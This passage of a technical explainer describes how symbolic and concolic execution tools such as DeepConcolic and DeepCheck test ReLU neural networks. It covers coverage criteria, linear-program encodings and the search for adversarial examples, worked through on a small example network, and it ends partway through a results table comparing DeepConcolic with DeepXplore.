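# Symbolic and concolic execution tools for testing deep neural networks

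## How a ReLU network can be read as a branching program

Symbolic and concolic execution are software testing methods that use a program's code to work out which inputs would send it down which path. Since 2018, several research groups have applied them to deep neural networks. Early tools include DeepConcolic and DeepCheck, both from 2018, and later ones include NeuroSPF, PyCT and PyFair. All of them rely on the fact that computing a ReLU, a very common building block of networks, amounts to running an if-statement. A network of ReLU units therefore has an equivalent program with ordinary branches, which these methods can explore.

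### Networks, labels and adversarial examples

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. The first layer holds the input features (for an image, the pixel values), the last holds the outputs, and the layers between them are the hidden layers. Each hidden unit, or neuron, first takes a weighted sum of the outputs v1, …, vp of the layer before it and adds a constant called the bias:

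u = w1·v1 + … + wp·vp + b

The unit then applies an activation function to u. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A unit is active when u is positive, and passes u on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Training sets the weights and biases. The testing tools start from a trained network, so these are constants and only the inputs can vary.

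A classifier computes one score for each class and labels an input with the highest-scoring class. Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Removing softmax therefore doesn't change the label, so Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, remove it and analyse the remaining ReLU network.

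A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

- u1 = x1 − x2
- u2 = x1 + x2 − 1
- score A = ReLU(u1)
- score B = 2·ReLU(u2) + 0.05

For the input (0.9, 0.3), u1 is 0.6 and u2 is 0.2. Score A is therefore 0.6, score B is 0.45, and the label is A.

These tools mostly look for a fault called an adversarial example, which is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the network labels differently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with the discovery and notes that the change to the input can be too small for a person to see.

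The two most important measures of closeness here are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change made to any single feature, and the L0 distance, which is the number of features changed. One input can be nearer than another in L∞ distance but farther in L0 distance. Suppose A is the correct label at (0.9, 0.3). Raising x2 to 0.36 gives scores of 0.54 for A and 0.57 for B, so (0.9, 0.36) is an adversarial example at L∞ distance 0.06 and L0 distance 1. The input (0.94, 0.34) also gets label B, with scores of 0.60 for A and 0.61 for B. Its L∞ distance is smaller, at 0.04, but its L0 distance is larger, at 2.

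Neither distance determines whether the new label is wrong. Ideally, a tester would check that the network agrees with a careful human on every input, but labelling every input is impractical. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual compromise, which is to pick a distance and a bound and assume that any input within the bound of a labelled one deserves the same label. The paper adds that the right bound depends on the problem and that researchers have not agreed on the best distance. An adversarial example is therefore a fault relative to the distance and bound the tester chose.

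### Symbolic and concolic execution

Ordinary testing runs a program on particular values. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, proposed running it on symbols instead, so that each variable holds a formula over the unknown inputs. Assignments cause no trouble, since the formulas just get longer. The interesting part is what happens at an if-statement. Here is a short function, lightly simplified from one that Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART*, used in 2005:

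```
h(x, y):
    if x != y:
        if 2*x == x + 10:
            error
    return 0
```

Symbolic execution starts with two unknowns, x0 and y0, and with a path condition, which is the list of conditions an input must satisfy to follow the path taken so far. At the start the list is empty. The first if-statement could go either way, so the execution forks. One copy adds x0 = y0 to its path condition and returns. The other adds x0 ≠ y0, reaches the inner if-statement and forks again. The function has three complete paths:

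- x0 = y0, which returns normally
- x0 ≠ y0 and 2·x0 ≠ x0 + 10, which also returns normally
- x0 ≠ y0 and 2·x0 = x0 + 10, which reaches the error

A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, can then produce a test for each path. For the path that reaches the error, it must return x0 = 10 and any y0 other than 10.

One symbolic run stands for a whole class of ordinary runs, because every input that satisfies a path condition follows that path. King showed that no class is empty, because an execution forks only when both outcomes are possible given the conditions gathered so far. He also showed that no two classes overlap, because any two paths split at some if-statement, where one gains a condition and the other gains its negation.

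King called this an ideal. For most programs the tree of paths is infinite, and deciding whether a branch is possible can require theorem proving that no machine can do in general. Concolic execution is less demanding. The tool runs the program on a concrete input, records that run's path condition, and then solves for an input that would take a different path.

On the function above, DART first tried the random values x = 269167349 and y = 889801541. The run passed the first test and failed the second, so DART recorded the conditions x0 ≠ y0 and 2·x0 ≠ x0 + 10. It then kept the first condition, negated the last, and solved x0 ≠ y0 and 2·x0 = x0 + 10. The solution was x = 10 with y unchanged, and the second run hit the error. Each random test would have had about a 1 in 2^32 chance of hitting the error, because x is a 32-bit integer and must equal exactly 10.

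The word "concolic" is short for "cooperative concrete and symbolic" and comes from Sen, Marinov and Agha's (2005) paper on *CUTE*, a tool for testing C code. DART and CUTE both restrict their formulas to linear arithmetic, which allows adding terms and multiplying an unknown by a constant, but not multiplying two unknowns. When a program uses nonlinear arithmetic, the tools substitute concrete values from the current run. This lets the search continue, but it may miss some paths.

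### From a ReLU unit to an if-statement

Code that evaluates a neural network does not look like a promising subject for any of this. It multiplies and adds, in the same order, whatever the input. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, the first paper on DeepCheck, put the lack of branching first among the obstacles. Their remedy was to write the ReLU out in full. In their translation each hidden unit becomes a fragment like this:

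```
val = bias
for each unit j in the previous layer:
    val = val + weight[j] * output[j]
if val > 0:
    result = val
else:
    result = 0
```

The loop always runs once per unit in the previous layer, so it adds no paths. The only branch that depends on the input is the final if-statement, and there is one for each hidden unit. Every run of the translated program executes all of these if-statements, so its path is determined by which hidden units are active, which is the input's activation pattern.

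The translated network is in some ways easier to analyze than ordinary software. A feed-forward network has finitely many paths, whereas a program can have infinitely many if the number of times a loop runs depends on the input, as the review article *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* points out. The network's branches are also simple. King explained symbolic execution using a toy language whose if-statements could test only whether an arithmetic expression was at least zero, which is almost exactly the test a ReLU makes.

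The translation preserves the network's computation exactly, but the resulting branches may not be a good guide to what is worth testing. A programmer usually writes a branch for a reason, so an untested branch is an untested piece of intended behaviour, but nobody chose the branches of a trained network in that way. Sun, Huang and colleagues make the related point in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a network's control flow does not capture what it learned in training, so it is not obvious what a good set of tests should cover.

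### Why one pattern gives linear inequalities

An activation pattern determines the outcome of every if-statement in the translated program. An active unit outputs its weighted sum, and an inactive one outputs 0. Under a fixed pattern, each unit in the first hidden layer is therefore a linear function of the inputs (strictly, affine, because it includes a constant). Each unit in the next layer is a weighted sum of those functions, so it is also linear, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer, including the output scores.

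The path condition contains one inequality for each hidden unit j, of the form

Bj + Cj,1·x1 + … + Cj,t·xt > 0 (if unit j is active), or ≤ 0 (if it is inactive)

where x1, …, xt are the inputs left as unknowns and the numbers Bj and Cj,i follow from the weights, the biases and the pattern. If a tool leaves only one pixel symbolic and keeps the others at their values in the image, t is 1 and each inequality is just a bound on that pixel.

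Depth does not spoil this, as a small case from Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, shows. Their network has inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units. The sums in the first hidden layer are x, y and −y. Take the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are active and the third is not:

1. The first layer requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, and it outputs x, y and 0.
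2. The sums in the second layer are then y − x, y and 0. The pattern requires y − x > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0.
3. The output of the network is the first of these values minus the second plus the third, which is (y − x) − y + 0 = −x.

Six branch conditions have boiled down to 0 < x < y, and for every input in that region the network computes −x.

This makes the software-testing techniques usable. Products of two unknowns, which forced DART to fall back on concrete values, never arise, because one factor is always a trained weight. A linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, can represent all inputs that share a pattern, and solvers handle linear programs efficiently. The requirement that one class outscore another is also linear on a fixed pattern, so a tool can add it to the same program. It can also add a bound on the L∞ distance, which sets an upper and a lower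 limit on each feature.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the region belonging to a pattern is also convex. If two inputs have the same pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them.

### The patterns of the example network

The example network has two hidden units and so four conceivable patterns. All four occur:

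| u1 | u2 | Path condition | Input | Score A | Score B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.45 | A |
| active | inactive | x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.05 | A |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0 | 0.45 | B |
| inactive | inactive | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 | (0.1, 0.6) | 0 | 0.05 | B |

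On a drawing of the input square, the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1 are the two diagonals, and each pattern owns one of the four triangles between them. For the input (0.9, 0.3) both units are active, so both ReLUs drop out and the scores become

- score A = x1 − x2
- score B = 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.05 = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.95

Putting in 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.6 and 0.45 again. The same two formulas hold everywhere in that triangle but are not guaranteed to hold outside it.

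A network with n units has at most 2^n patterns, but some of these may be impossible. Suppose the example network had a third hidden unit with u3 = x1 − 0.8. Of the eight conceivable patterns, the one with u1 and u2 inactive and u3 active could never occur. If u1 and u2 are inactive, then x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Adding these inequalities gives 2·x1 ≤ 1, so x1 is at most 0.5, but u3 is active only when x1 exceeds 0.8. In symbolic execution, such a path is called infeasible.

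For one hidden layer of m units and n inputs, with weights and biases in no special alignment, Hanin and Rolnick give the number of reachable patterns as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n). Three units and two inputs therefore yield 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 of the 8 conceivable patterns. The shortfall can be far larger in deeper networks. The six-unit network of Stargalla and colleagues reaches only 7 of its 64 conceivable patterns.

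However, the same formula gives the full 2^m when a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepConcolic, describes a test suite that covers every pattern as intractable for networks of practical size, so a tool has to choose which patterns to examine.

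### Staying on a pattern or leaving it

After running a network on a concrete input, called the seed input, a tool can keep the path condition and solve for a different input that would cause a violation on the same path, or it can alter the path condition to reach other paths. In software testing, Sen and colleagues credit the first approach to Larson and Austin and the second to DART.

DeepCheck stays on the pattern. It keeps the path condition of the seed input and adds the requirement that another label win. In the example network, starting from (0.9, 0.3), the requirement is that score B exceed score A:

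2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.95 > x1 − x2, which simplifies to x1 + 3·x2 > 1.95

If x2 is the only symbolic input and x1 stays at 0.9, the solutions are all values of x2 above 0.35 and below 0.9, the point at which u1 would switch off. The earlier adversarial example, (0.9, 0.36), is one of these. If x1 is the only symbolic input, this pattern has no solution, because x1 would have to exceed 1.05, which is outside the allowed range. Changing x1 alone can still change the label under a different pattern, since lowering it to 0.2 switches both units off and gives label B, with scores of 0 and 0.05.

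DeepConcolic, by contrast, mostly looks for an input with a new pattern. It negates the condition of a chosen unit and solves again, much as DART negated a branch. Negating the condition on u2 gives x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0, and (0.8, 0.1) is a solution. Its scores are 0.7 and 0.05, so the label is still A and the test has found no fault. Negating the condition on u1 instead, and dropping the condition on u2 because it comes later in the program, allows (0.6, 0.65). This input is labelled B, but its L∞ distance from the seed input is 0.35, more than a third of a feature's range, and a tester might well decide that B is correct that far away. A search for new patterns therefore needs a separate rule, called an oracle, to decide which of the inputs it finds count as faults.

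## How DeepConcolic generates tests

DeepConcolic starts from a trained network and one or more inputs, and keeps adding inputs until they exercise enough of the network. A coverage criterion defines what counts as enough. It is a rule that lists what the test suite (the inputs gathered so far) must exercise. Each item on the list is a requirement, for example that some test activates a particular unit. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues give an algorithm that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

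```
suite = {seed}
failed = {}
while some requirement is neither satisfied nor failed:
    repeat:
        pick a test t from the suite and an open requirement r
        compute a new input t' from t and r by symbolic analysis
        if t' is valid:
            add t' to the suite and leave the inner loop
        else if the budget for r has run out:
            add r to failed and leave the inner loop
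pass the suite to the oracle
```

DeepConcolic runs the network on its existing tests to pick a test t and a requirement r, which is the concrete half of the loop. It then computes a new test t' symbolically. DeepConcolic can return to any test in the suite, whereas DART, a tool for ordinary programs, altered the path of the run it had just finished.

The seed can be a single input. Sun and colleagues started from one random image when they tested for neuron coverage, and from 1,000 sampled images for two more demanding criteria. The tool also uses one seed input by default, according to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021). The user chooses a criterion and a distance measure, and the tool then selects a search method for the symbolic part.

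### Writing requirements as formulas

By 2018 researchers had proposed several coverage criteria for networks, most of them with their own test generator. Sun and colleagues wanted one algorithm that could serve them all, so they expressed the criteria in a common language, a fragment of quantified linear arithmetic over the rationals. A requirement in this language has three layers:

- Arithmetic expressions add, subtract and rescale the values of units. For each unit n and test t there are two such values, the weighted sum u(n, t) and the output v(n, t) that the ReLU makes of it.
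- Conditions compare an expression with zero. They can be joined by "and", negated, or counted, as in "at least three of these ten conditions hold".
- A quantifier in front ("there is a test t such that" or "for all tests t") turns the condition into a requirement. It can also range over pairs of tests.

Expressions in the language are linear because they never multiply two unknowns. They can still describe activation, because a unit is active when v(n, t) − u(n, t) = 0, a condition written below as act(n, t). This counts a unit whose sum is exactly 0 as active, although the usual definition requires a positive sum. The difference matters because linear programs often return solutions that lie exactly on a boundary.

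In a requirement, "there is a test" refers to tests in the current suite, not to every possible input. Checking a requirement is therefore quick, since it only involves running the tests and comparing some numbers. Sun and colleagues show that this takes time polynomial in the size of the suite. Deciding whether any suite could satisfy a given requirement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case.

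Coverage is the share of requirements that the suite satisfies:

coverage = number of satisfied requirements / number of requirements

The denominator includes requirements that no input can meet. Suppose the example network had an extra hidden unit with u3 = x1 + x2 − 3. Both inputs are at most 1, so this unit could never be active, and neuron coverage could never exceed two thirds.

### Neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage

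Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, has one requirement for each hidden unit n:

there is a test t with act(n, t)

Neuron coverage resembles statement coverage in ordinary software testing, where every line of code must run at least once. Some versions require more than activation. For instance, *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) describes neuron coverage as raising each neuron's value above some threshold.

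Sign-sign coverage comes from a stricter tradition. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a criterion for if-statements that combine several conditions, and the avionics standard DO-178C requires it. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 version of their earlier *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

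| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, and the decision changes with it. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 for the third.

To carry this over to a network, the paper treats a unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. The "sign" of a unit is whether it is active. For every unit m in one hidden layer and every unit n in the next, sign-sign coverage requires the following:

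there are tests t and t' with
- act(m, t) ≠ act(m, t')
- act(n, t) ≠ act(n, t')
- act(m', t) = act(m', t') for every other unit m' in the same layer as m

The paper gives a small example with two inputs, three units in each hidden layer and no biases. The first hidden layer computes p1 = 4·x1 + x2, p2 = −2·x2 and p3 = −x1 + x2. One unit in the second layer computes q1 = 2·ReLU(p1) − 7·ReLU(p2) + ReLU(p3). Two tests give these sums:

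| Test | p1 | p2 | p3 | q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Between the tests, p1 and q1 switch off, while p2 stays active (its sum of 0 counts as active) and p3 stays inactive. The tests therefore cover the pair (p1, q1).

Sun and colleagues describe such a pair of tests as evidence that p1 independently affects q1, but the example doesn't really support that. q1's value of −14 comes entirely from p2, whose output rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. If p1 had stayed at 0.4, q1 would have been −13.2 and would still have switched off. In MC/DC, holding the other conditions fixed removes their influence because a condition is only ever true or false, whereas a unit's output can change even when its sign is held fixed. Sign-sign coverage therefore shows that two units changed state together while the rest of a layer kept its signs,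 which is weaker than showing that one change caused the other.

In the same network, a second-layer unit can also switch on or off while every first-layer unit keeps its sign. For cases like this, the paper adds three companion criteria, which require a large change of value instead of a change of sign in the condition, the decision or both. The DeepConcolic paper uses only the sign-sign version.

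In a network with at least two hidden layers, full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because every hidden unit belongs to some pair, and a unit that has different states on two tests is active on one of them. But sign-sign coverage has many more requirements. One network in the 2019 paper, with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 units, has 152 requirements for neuron coverage and 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 for sign-sign coverage.

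### Neuron boundary coverage and Lipschitz coverage

Neuron boundary coverage, from a set of criteria that Ma and colleagues called DeepGauge, is concerned with extreme values. Each hidden unit n has a lower bound low(n) and an upper bound high(n), and contributes two requirements:

- there is a test t with u(n, t) > high(n)
- there is a test t with u(n, t) < low(n)

The bounds can come from the training data. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, for instance, high(n) is the unit's largest value on any training input, so a test that exceeds it gives the unit a value that no training input produced.

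Lipschitz coverage doesn't mention individual units at all. A network is Lipschitz continuous with constant c if the distance between two outputs is never more than c times the distance between the corresponding inputs. A small constant limits how much a small change in the input can do. A requirement takes a proposed constant c and a region X of the input space, such as everything within some distance of one image, and asks for a counterexample:

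there are tests t and t' in X with ‖out(t) − out(t')‖ > c·‖t − t'‖

Here out(t) is the list of output scores and ‖·‖ is the chosen measure of distance.

The paper's own formula has v[x]1, defined as the values of the input layer, in place of out(t). The wording is the same in the preprint and the published version. Read literally, the formula would compare a distance with itself, so the ratio would always be 1 and every constant of 1 or more would be safe for every network. But Sun and colleagues report ratios as high as 10.38 in their experiments, so the formula must be meant to refer to a later layer, most likely the output.

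On the example network with L∞ distance, the inputs (0.9, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.4) are 0.1 apart. Their scores are (0.6, 0.45) and (0.6, 0.85), which are 0.4 apart. The ratio is 4, so any proposed constant below 4 is too small. No pair has a higher ratio, because score B changes by at most 2 per unit change in either feature, and score A by at most 1. A requirement with c = 5 therefore cannot be satisfied. Sun and colleagues say that full Lipschitz coverage is usually unattainable.

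### Choosing a test and a requirement

DeepConcolic may have hundreds of unmet requirements at any moment, and many existing tests it could start from to meet them. Each attempt requires a call to a solver, so the tool first estimates which attempt is most promising. It turns every requirement into a numerical score, computes that score for the existing tests by running the network, and picks the pair of test and requirement with the highest score.

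For neuron coverage, the score of test t for a unit n in layer k is

c(k) · u(n, t)

An uncovered unit has a negative sum on every test so far, so the highest-scoring pair is the unit that seems closest to switching on and the test on which it comes closest.

The factor c(k) is a constant for each layer that adjusts for the fact that sums in different layers can differ greatly in size. In the paper's example, the lowest sum is −10 in one layer and −100 in the next. Suppose a unit in the first of these layers has a sum of −1 and a unit in the second has a sum of −2. The first unit is nearer to activation by raw sum, but factors of 1/10 and 1/100 change the scores to −0.1 and −0.02, so the second unit is nearer relative to its layer. Sun and colleagues estimate the factors by running the network on a large sample of inputs and bringing the layers' average values to the same magnitude.

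The other criteria follow the same idea:

- For sign-sign coverage the score is −c(k)·|u(m, t)|, where m is the condition unit. It is highest when m is about to change state in either direction. The decision unit does not enter into it.
- For neuron boundary coverage the score is c(k)·(u(n, t) − high(n)) or c(k)·(low(n) − u(n, t)), depending on the bound.
- For Lipschitz coverage the tool scores pairs of tests by ‖out(t) − out(t')‖ − c·‖t − t'‖, the amount by which they come near to refuting the constant c.

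These are heuristics, and Sun and colleagues say that there are alternatives. One limitation is that the factor corrects for differences between layers but not within a layer. For example, two units with sums x1 + x2 − 1 and 10·(x1 + x2 − 1) switch on at the same inputs, but on the input (0.6, 0.2) their sums are −0.2 and −2, so the rule ranks the first well ahead of the second.

### The linear program

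Once the tool has chosen a test t and a unit n to activate, it needs an input that activates n. Whether n activates depends on the units before it, each of which has two possible states. The tool keeps all of these units in the states they have on t, so it only has to solve a linear program rather than also choose a state for each unit.

Sun, Huang and Kroening developed this encoding earlier in 2018, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, where Sun and colleagues used it to generate pairs of tests for sign-sign coverage and its companions. DeepConcolic adopts it and adds the ranking step. The unknowns are the features x1, x2 and so on of the new input, a sum u and an output v for each earlier unit, the sum of the target unit n, and a distance d. The program is:

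minimise d, subject to
- −d ≤ xi − ti ≤ d, for every feature i
- u = bias + weighted sum of the outputs v of the previous layer, for n and for every unit in the layers before it
- u ≥ 0 and v = u, for every earlier unit that is active on t
- u < 0 and v = 0, for every earlier unit that is inactive on t
- u ≥ 0 for the target unit n

The first line makes d the L∞ distance between the new input and t, so the solver returns the closest input that meets the other conditions. Features also have to stay within their allowed range. Linear programming solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as u < 0, so an implementation has to use u ≤ 0 or a small margin.

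The program omits the other units in n's layer and all units in later layers because they do not affect n. The new input can put these units in any state.

Take the example network from the seed (0.6, 0.2). Its sums are u1 = 0.4 and u2 = −0.2, so only the first unit is active and neuron coverage stands at one half. The scores are 0.4 for A and 0.05 for B, which gives label A. The one open requirement is to activate the second unit. It lies in the first hidden layer, so there are no earlier signs to fix, and the program shrinks to this:

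minimise d, subject to
- x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0
- −d ≤ x1 − 0.6 ≤ d
- −d ≤ x2 − 0.2 ≤ d
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

The two features of the seed add up to 0.8 and have to reach 1. Neither can rise by more than d, so d must be at least 0.1, and the only solution at that distance is (0.7, 0.3). There u2 is exactly 0, which DeepConcolic's definition counts as active. (Under the usual definition the tool would need a slightly larger step, to something like (0.701, 0.301).)

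The programs for other criteria are variations on this one. For a pair of units m and n under sign-sign coverage, the tool keeps the earlier layers as they are on t, flips the signs of m and n, and holds the rest of m's layer fixed. The new input and t together cover the pair. The criterion has no condition on the layers before m, so the program is stricter than necessary.

For neuron boundary coverage, the paper's method keeps the whole activation pattern of the test input t and adds either u > high(n) or u < low(n), whichever bound is closer to the neuron's current sum u. This works only if that bound and the current sum are on the same side of zero. For example, keeping the pattern requires an active neuron to satisfy u ≥ 0, so u can't also fall below a negative lower bound. In such a case, an implementation would have to drop the sign constraint on the target neuron.

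### Why failure doesn't prove that a unit is unreachable

A linear program with no solution is called infeasible. For a target unit beyond the first hidden layer, infeasibility means only that no input can activate the unit while the earlier layers keep the states they have on t. An input that changes those states may still activate it.

To see this, give the example network a second hidden layer with one unit z:

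z = ReLU(u2) − ReLU(u1) − 0.1

On the seed (0.6, 0.2), the first unit is active and the second is not. With those states fixed, z equals −(x1 − x2) − 0.1. The first unit stays active only if x1 − x2 is at least 0, so z is at most −0.1 and the program is infeasible. However, the input (0.3, 0.9) does activate z, since it gives u1 = −0.6 and u2 = 0.2, and hence z = 0.2 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.1.

The test that the tool generated a moment ago offers a way out. On (0.7, 0.3), both units in the first layer count as active. With those states fixed,

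z = (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) − 0.1 = 2·x2 − 1.1

which reaches 0 when x2 is 0.55. The program is now feasible, and (0.7, 0.55) is a solution at distance 0.25. So a requirement that fails from one test may succeed from another, and a growing suite gives the tool more patterns to start from.

The ranking rule gives the tests (0.6, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) the same score, because z is −0.5 on both, although only one leads to a new test. The pseudocode would also select the same pair again after a failed attempt, because the ranking depends only on the suite and the open requirements, and a failure changes neither. An implementation has to move on to the next-best pair, but the paper does not explain how.

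The linear program is therefore guaranteed to return a pair of inputs only when one exists among inputs that share the fixed signs, although *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* claims the guarantee holds whenever any pair exists. The paper's experiments fit this reading. Pairs of units in deeper layers, where the program fixes more signs, were often harder to cover, and the paper recommends a larger set of starting inputs in that case.

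The first hidden layer is an exception. No hidden layer comes before it, so infeasibility there proves that no allowed input activates the unit. Proving this for a deeper unit would require showing that the program is infeasible for every reachable pattern of all the earlier layers, and the number of those patterns can grow exponentially. DeepConcolic instead stops searching when its budget runs out and records the requirement as failed. Coverage below 100% can therefore reflect units that no allowed input activates, units that the search missed, or both.

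### Searches that don't use a linear program

Linear programming requires a linear distance measure and a network that behaves linearly once the activation pattern is fixed. Convolutional layers meet the second requirement because each of their units is also a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid, don't meet it, so for these, and for very large networks, the 2019 paper replaces the linear program with a search that follows the network's gradient.

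L∞ distance can be expressed with linear constraints over continuous unknowns. Ordinary straight-line distance (L2) cannot, because it involves squares. L0 distance cannot either, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a feature changes by any amount.

For L0, DeepConcolic uses an optimisation method that Ruan and colleagues had designed to measure robustness under that distance. The goal of the optimisation is to meet the requirement by finding an input on which unit n is active, or one on which m and n have changed state and the rest of m's layer has not. Sun and colleagues found this too slow for sign-sign coverage, so they left sign-sign coverage out of their L0 experiments.

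Lipschitz requirements need another method, because they ask for a pair of inputs and not for a particular pattern. Here the tool uses compass search, which looks for the maximum of a function without using derivatives. In its basic form it tries a step up and a step down in each feature, moves whenever this improves the result, and shortens the step when nothing does. For a region with centre t0 and radius Δ, DeepConcolic applies it in stages:

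1. Keep t0 fixed and search within the region for an input t1 whose output is as far as possible from the output of t0. After each move, check whether the ratio of output distance to input distance exceeds the proposed constant c. If it does, the pair refutes c and the search is over.
2. If the search settles without success, keep the best t1 and look for a second input t2, also within the region, whose output is as far as possible from that of t1. If this fails as well, put t2 in the place of t1 and repeat.
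3. When the ratio stops improving, give up on c and return the best pair found.

The requirement concerns a ratio, but the first stage deliberately simplifies the problem by maximising only the output distance. The input distance can't exceed Δ, so the output distance divided by Δ is a lower bound on the ratio, and increasing the output distance raises that bound.

On the example network, let the centre be (0.9, 0.3), the radius 0.1 and c = 3. The first stage can reach (1.0, 0.4), where the ratio is 4, so 3 is not a valid constant. With c = 5, the search continues to the second stage. The point (0.8, 0.2), with scores of 0.6 and 0.05, has the output farthest from that of (1.0, 0.4). The outputs are 0.8 apart and the inputs are 0.2 apart, so the ratio is still 4 and the search fails. In this case 5 is a valid constant, but a failed search does not prove this in general, because compass search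 can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

It is debatable whether these two methods are symbolic. Sun and colleagues argue that they are, because an optimiser, like a constraint solver, works with a set of test cases in a single run. The linear program is symbolic in King's original sense, and its infeasibility proves that no input on the given path meets the requirement. Compass search runs the network on one concrete input after another and compares the results. It builds no path condition and would work just as well on a network whose code is unavailable. So "concolic" describes DeepConcolic well when it uses linear programs, but only loosely when it searches for Lipschitz constants. For L0 distance, the paper summarises the optimiser too briefly to settle the question, but its summary mentions no path condition.

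### The validity check and the oracle

DeepConcolic checks each new input against a set O of inputs whose labels are assumed to be correct, such as the training data. The new input is valid if it lies within a distance b of at least one member of O. Otherwise the tool discards it and tries again. An input too far from every member of O is useless as a test, even if it satisfies its requirement, because nobody knows its correct label.

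This check measures distance from O, which limits how far generated tests can drift from the seed. The linear program cannot do this because it minimises the distance to t, the test it started from, and t may itself be a generated input. A chain of short steps could therefore end far from the seed.

When the loop ends, the robustness oracle finds the nearest member of O to each test in the suite and compares the network's labels for the two. If the labels differ, the test counts as an adversarial example. Sun and colleagues collected adversarial examples up to an L∞ distance of 0.3 or an L0 distance of 100 pixels. These limits are generous for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so 100 pixels is about an eighth of it. At such distances, the assumption that both inputs deserve the same label may well fail, and the oracle would then report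 a fault where the network is right.

DeepConcolic doesn't use the oracle to generate tests. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage over other coverage tools of the time, which built the search for a wrong label into their objectives, and it does make the oracle easy to replace. It also means that the search doesn't target faults. The linear program contains no condition on the output scores, so any adversarial example it produces is a by-product of the search for coverage.

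The example network shows how that can go wrong. Let O contain only the seed (0.6, 0.2), with A as its correct label, and let b be 0.3. The generated test (0.7, 0.3) is 0.1 away from the seed, so it is valid. Its scores are 0.4 for A and 0.05 for B, so it gets label A like the seed and passes the oracle. The suite's two tests now give 100% neuron coverage, so no requirement is open and the tool stops without having found a fault.

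The network does have faults near the seed, however. The input (0.9, 0.4) is within 0.3 of the seed and gets label B, with scores of 0.5 for A and 0.65 for B, so the oracle would have reported it. The input (0.9, 0.3), only 0.1 away, still gets label A. Both units are active on both inputs, so neuron coverage does not distinguish them. If (0.9, 0.3) had been the seed, neuron coverage would have been complete from the start, and DeepConcolic would not have generated any tests.

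## What DeepConcolic found and what coverage shows

Sun and colleagues use coverage as a proxy for confidence in a network's safety. Their 2018 experiments therefore measured how much coverage DeepConcolic could reach and how many adversarial examples were among the tests it generated. The results are good evidence that the tool can raise coverage, but most later studies cast doubt on whether raising coverage is a good way to find faults.

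### Neuron coverage compared with DeepXplore

The experiments used networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Each run could take up to 12 hours on a 24-core machine, and the coverage figures are averages over at least 10 runs.

The rival tool was DeepXplore, which takes several networks trained for the same task and follows their gradients to alter an image. It tries to make the networks disagree and to activate units that are still inactive. Because it needs more than one network, Sun and colleagues gave it their own network as the target and added two that come with the tool. DeepXplore has three modes, which allow different changes to the image: "light" alters the brightness, "occlusion" covers one area, and "blackout" blanks out small patches. Both tools started from a single random image, and reached the following neuron coverage:

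| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L∞ distance | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 distance | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, light | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

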